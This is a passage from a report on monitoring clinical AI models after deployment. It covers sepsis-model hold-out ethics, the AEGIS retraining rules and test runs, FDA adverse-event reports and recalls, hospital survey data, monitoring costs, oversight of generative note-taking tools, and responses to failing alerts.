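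They think hold-out sets can be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission within a year. The danger is rarely immediate, and the score is one small part of the doctor's decision. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they consider a hold-out set a gross violation of research ethics even with consent, because a missed case could be fatal and patients already in hospital cannot choose freely.

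Chislett and colleagues also point out that the usual justification for a randomised trial, real uncertainty about which treatment is better, is hard to apply here. If a score helps patients, withholding it harms them, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. However, a hospital often doesn't know whether its current version still helps, or whether a new one is better. Assigning the two versions at random would be much easier to justify, although it would not supply records unaffected by any score. Hospitals could also introduce a score in stages. A Welsh study did this in random order with a model that predicts emergency admissions, so that patients who had not yet received the score could serve as a comparison.

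### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

AEGIS combines several of these checks with rules for acting on them. Each time the developer retrains the model, the software tests the new version on a fixed set of patients and makes one of four decisions, checking the strictest rule first. In the sepsis demonstration, the main rules were:

- **Reject** if sensitivity is below 65%.
- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is barely above that floor, or more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
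- **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the inputs have shifted.
- **Approve** if the new version passes every check.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs too badly on the latest patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A hospital can therefore get an approval and an alarm together, meaning that the replacement is acceptable and the current version may be unsafe.

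| Run | What the researchers supplied | Sensitivity of new version | Inputs shifted, of 34 | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary records from one hospital | 72–75% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Records from a second hospital | 80.9% | 14 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | A clean batch, with second-hospital records in the training data | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme changes of scale | 69.7% | 34 | Approve | Yes |
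| 9 | A clean batch | 82.4% | 1 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and inputs | 42.8% | 34 | Reject | Yes |

The 65% floor alone would have caught only run 10. But the researchers designed runs 6 to 10 to trigger particular responses, so the results show that the software follows its rules. They don't show that it would catch real problems.

The results also raise doubts about the rules. Run 8 was approved although its sensitivity was lower than that of run 7, which went to clinical review. This was apparently because AEGIS defers the comparison with the first version when the alarm is on. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a problem in the field strengthens the case for a replacement. That makes sense if patients have changed, but if a laboratory feed is sending values in the wrong units, the hospital needs to repair the feed.

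Run 9 received full approval with a specificity of 85.6%, compared with 93.3% for the first version. On a ward with 1,000 admissions and 100 cases of sepsis, it would raise about 130 false alarms instead of 60. The thresholds were only illustrative, but nurses would surely have wanted someone to review that version before release.

The second demonstration used real differences between groups of patients. A neural network outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and the researchers scored the overlap with reference outlines from 0 to 1. AEGIS approved 5 of 12 retrained versions, two of them with an alarm, and rejected 7. The best version scored 0.742 on the fixed test patients. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected them all for falling below the best, although those tested on new batches mostly did better there than any earlier version. Whether these rejections were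 right depends on which kind of patient the hospital will treat, because the fixed test set can go out of date. If the rules had allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019 at each step, all five would have passed.

#### Detecting a change of hospital

Afdideh and colleagues also tested, without engineered faults, whether the input check could tell new batches of patients at the original hospital apart from batches at another hospital. The AUROC here is the chance that a random batch from the other hospital has more shifted inputs than one from the original hospital.

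| Patients in batch | AUROC | Average share of inputs shifted, other hospital | Batches from other hospital above the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 15% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 27% | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 40% | 100% |

With 100 patients per batch, the check ranked the batches perfectly but would not have given a warning, because no batch crossed the 30% limit. Reliable warnings required about 500 patients. An intensive care unit admitting 100 patients a month would take five months to collect that many. The unit could use a lower limit or combine several batches. The check raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, though the true false-alarm rate could still be a few per cent. A change of hospital alone never reached the 90% limit for the alarm.

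The input check cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. If doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, all 34 inputs could stay the same while the model's predictions became wrong. AEGIS might detect a fall in accuracy on the latest patients, but only after someone had labelled their records. The input check also tests each measurement separately, so it can miss a change in how two of them vary together.

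The sepsis model is a poor guide to how an alert would perform in live use, because it relied on a summary of each patient's entire stay in intensive care. Length of stay was among its most important inputs, but a real alert has to work before anyone knows how long the patient will stay.

### Why adverse-event reports miss gradual decline

Regulators also depend on reports from manufacturers and users. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public database of these reports and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a sample of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports, led by a machine that identifies bacteria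 and a blood glucose monitor.

The reports contained little of the information that a study of AI would need. None included the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The two recorded deaths were apparently unrelated to the device. In one reported injury, a heart test had missed a patient's disease, but the maker investigated and blamed a human analyst. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these counts without knowing how often people use each product.

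Even complete reports would rarely reveal a gradual decline. Suppose a model estimates an 80% risk of a disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model is badly calibrated, but a doctor who sees one of the healthy patients has nothing to report, because one in five patients with that score would be healthy even if the model were well calibrated. Doctors may also stop looking at a useless alert without telling anyone.

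Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on performance, including whether similar patients get similar results, and on changes to training data and new conditions of use. This would suit AI much better than waiting for individual accidents. But manufacturers often cannot see patients' outcomes, so hospitals would have to supply that data.

Recalls are another reason to doubt that reports give enough warning. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, after a median of 458 days on the market. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in 18 European countries. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices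 without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

### How many hospitals check, and who pays

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey in which hospitals described their own checks on predictive models.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
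| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models had risen since 2023, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey and found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of them, while 33% did none of the checks that widely.

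These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of hospitals responded, and a hospital that looked at one accuracy figure a year could count as monitoring. Between 15% and 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital did a given check. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who built a model will struggle to find out when the model changes.

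Monitoring can be expensive. If reviewing one patient's record takes ten minutes, checking 100 records a month for one system takes 200 hours a year. A hospital with 60 systems would need about seven full-time staff to check them all this way, so it has to concentrate on those that could do the most harm. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a recurring service and warns that treating it as general IT overhead can hide whether staff have time for it. According to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, economic studies often leave out the cost of retraining and monitoring, which makes AI look like better value than it is.

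Hospitals appear to spend little on monitoring AI. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book, a market research company. The median hospital set aside 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget for governing AI, with 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. This is weak evidence, but the gap is plausible because small hospitals have fewer specialists. It would be fairer for developers to pay for analyses that every customer needs and for hospitals to pay for checks on their own equipment and staff. Otherwise, the FDA's idea of asking for less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards would shift costs to hospitals.

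### Monitoring generative systems

Generative AI has spread faster than the methods for checking it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. Use of tools built into the record system, the only kind counted in the 2024 survey, nearly doubled from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from companies other than their record-system supplier.

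A sepsis model performs one task, but one language model may summarise records, answer patients' questions and draft letters. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the abilities that language-model tools share instead of monitoring each task separately. If the model starts leaving out medication changes when it summarises, staff responsible for several tools could learn of it from a single test. The hospital would still have to check each use, since an omission that is harmless in a billing summary could be dangerous in a discharge letter.

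*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares checking a model for unannounced changes by its supplier to the way laboratory staff check their machines, by regularly running samples with known results. Its panel tests how a model handles sensitive conversations by making it choose between fixed answers. Choices are easier to count than differences in wording, but a model that picks the right answer from a list may still write a poor one to a patient.

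*Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before looking at the AI's draft. It also recommends checking notes of difficult conversations more often and asking patients for feedback. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would check one note a day. If 1% of notes contained a serious error, that clinician would find one about every 100 working days, while 50 clinicians who pooled their results would find one about every two days. The hospital therefore needs somewhere to collect these errors, because otherwise each clinician may think the one they found was an isolated mistake.

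Hospitals can also build monitoring into a trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a randomised trial of an AI note-taking system in which a dashboard tracked performance, drift and users' comments during the study.

### Acting on an alarm

When a deployed system fails, someone must be responsible for acting on the warning, or everyone may assume that somebody else will. In the ONC survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating their models. It is sensible to share that work, but a committee that meets once a month cannot deal with a sepsis alert that fails on a Saturday night. One named clinician should be on duty with the authority to suspend the system, and the IT staff should know how to suspend it. The developer should have to investigate within an agreed time, because it has the model and the test results.

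*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies of deployed AI, found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to specific corrective steps. The right step depends on what caused the problem.

| What the investigation finds | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed is broken or uses the wrong units | Suspend the affected scores and repair the feed | Hospital IT staff |
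| The ranking is sound but the scores are too high or low | Recalibrate, then reconsider the threshold | Developer, with the hospital |
| A new version does worse than the old one on the same patients | Roll back to the old version | Whoever released the update |
| The inputs no longer predict the outcome as before | Retrain and test on recent patients, limiting use in the meantime | Developer |
| Fewer patients deteriorate because treatment works | Keep the model and correct the measurement | Monitoring team |
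| The cause is unknown and patients could be seriously harmed | Switch the system off and return to the backup procedure | Clinician on duty |

Retraining is often the wrong first response. It can train the model on errors from a broken data feed, or lower the risk scores of patients who survived because they were treated. AEGIS adds each new batch to the training data whatever it decides, so someone would have had to remove the 25,000 corrupted records by hand before the next run.

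Rolling back to the previous version is quick but works only if the update caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the old version may fail too, because it will have to process the same images. The hospital also needs a working copy of the old version, and it has to tell staff about the rollback as it would about any other update.

Switching a system off can do harm as well, so the hospital should compare care with the faulty system to care without it. Suppose staff with no alert would recognise 50 of every 100 sepsis cases in time. With the alert, they recognise every case it flags but only 20% of those it misses, because they have come to rely on it. If its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, staff recognise 68 cases, so it may be better to keep the alert running while the developer corrects it. If sensitivity falls to 35%, they recognise only 48, and the hospital should switch it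 off even without taking false alarms into account.

Staff who have used an alert for years may at first do worse without it than assumed in these figures. The hospital should therefore practise the backup procedure, such as regular checks by nurses, and add staff if necessary. After a repair, the hospital can run the alert without showing it to clinicians until there are enough new cases to show that the fault has gone. With 50 cases of sepsis a month, collecting 110 would take a little over two months.
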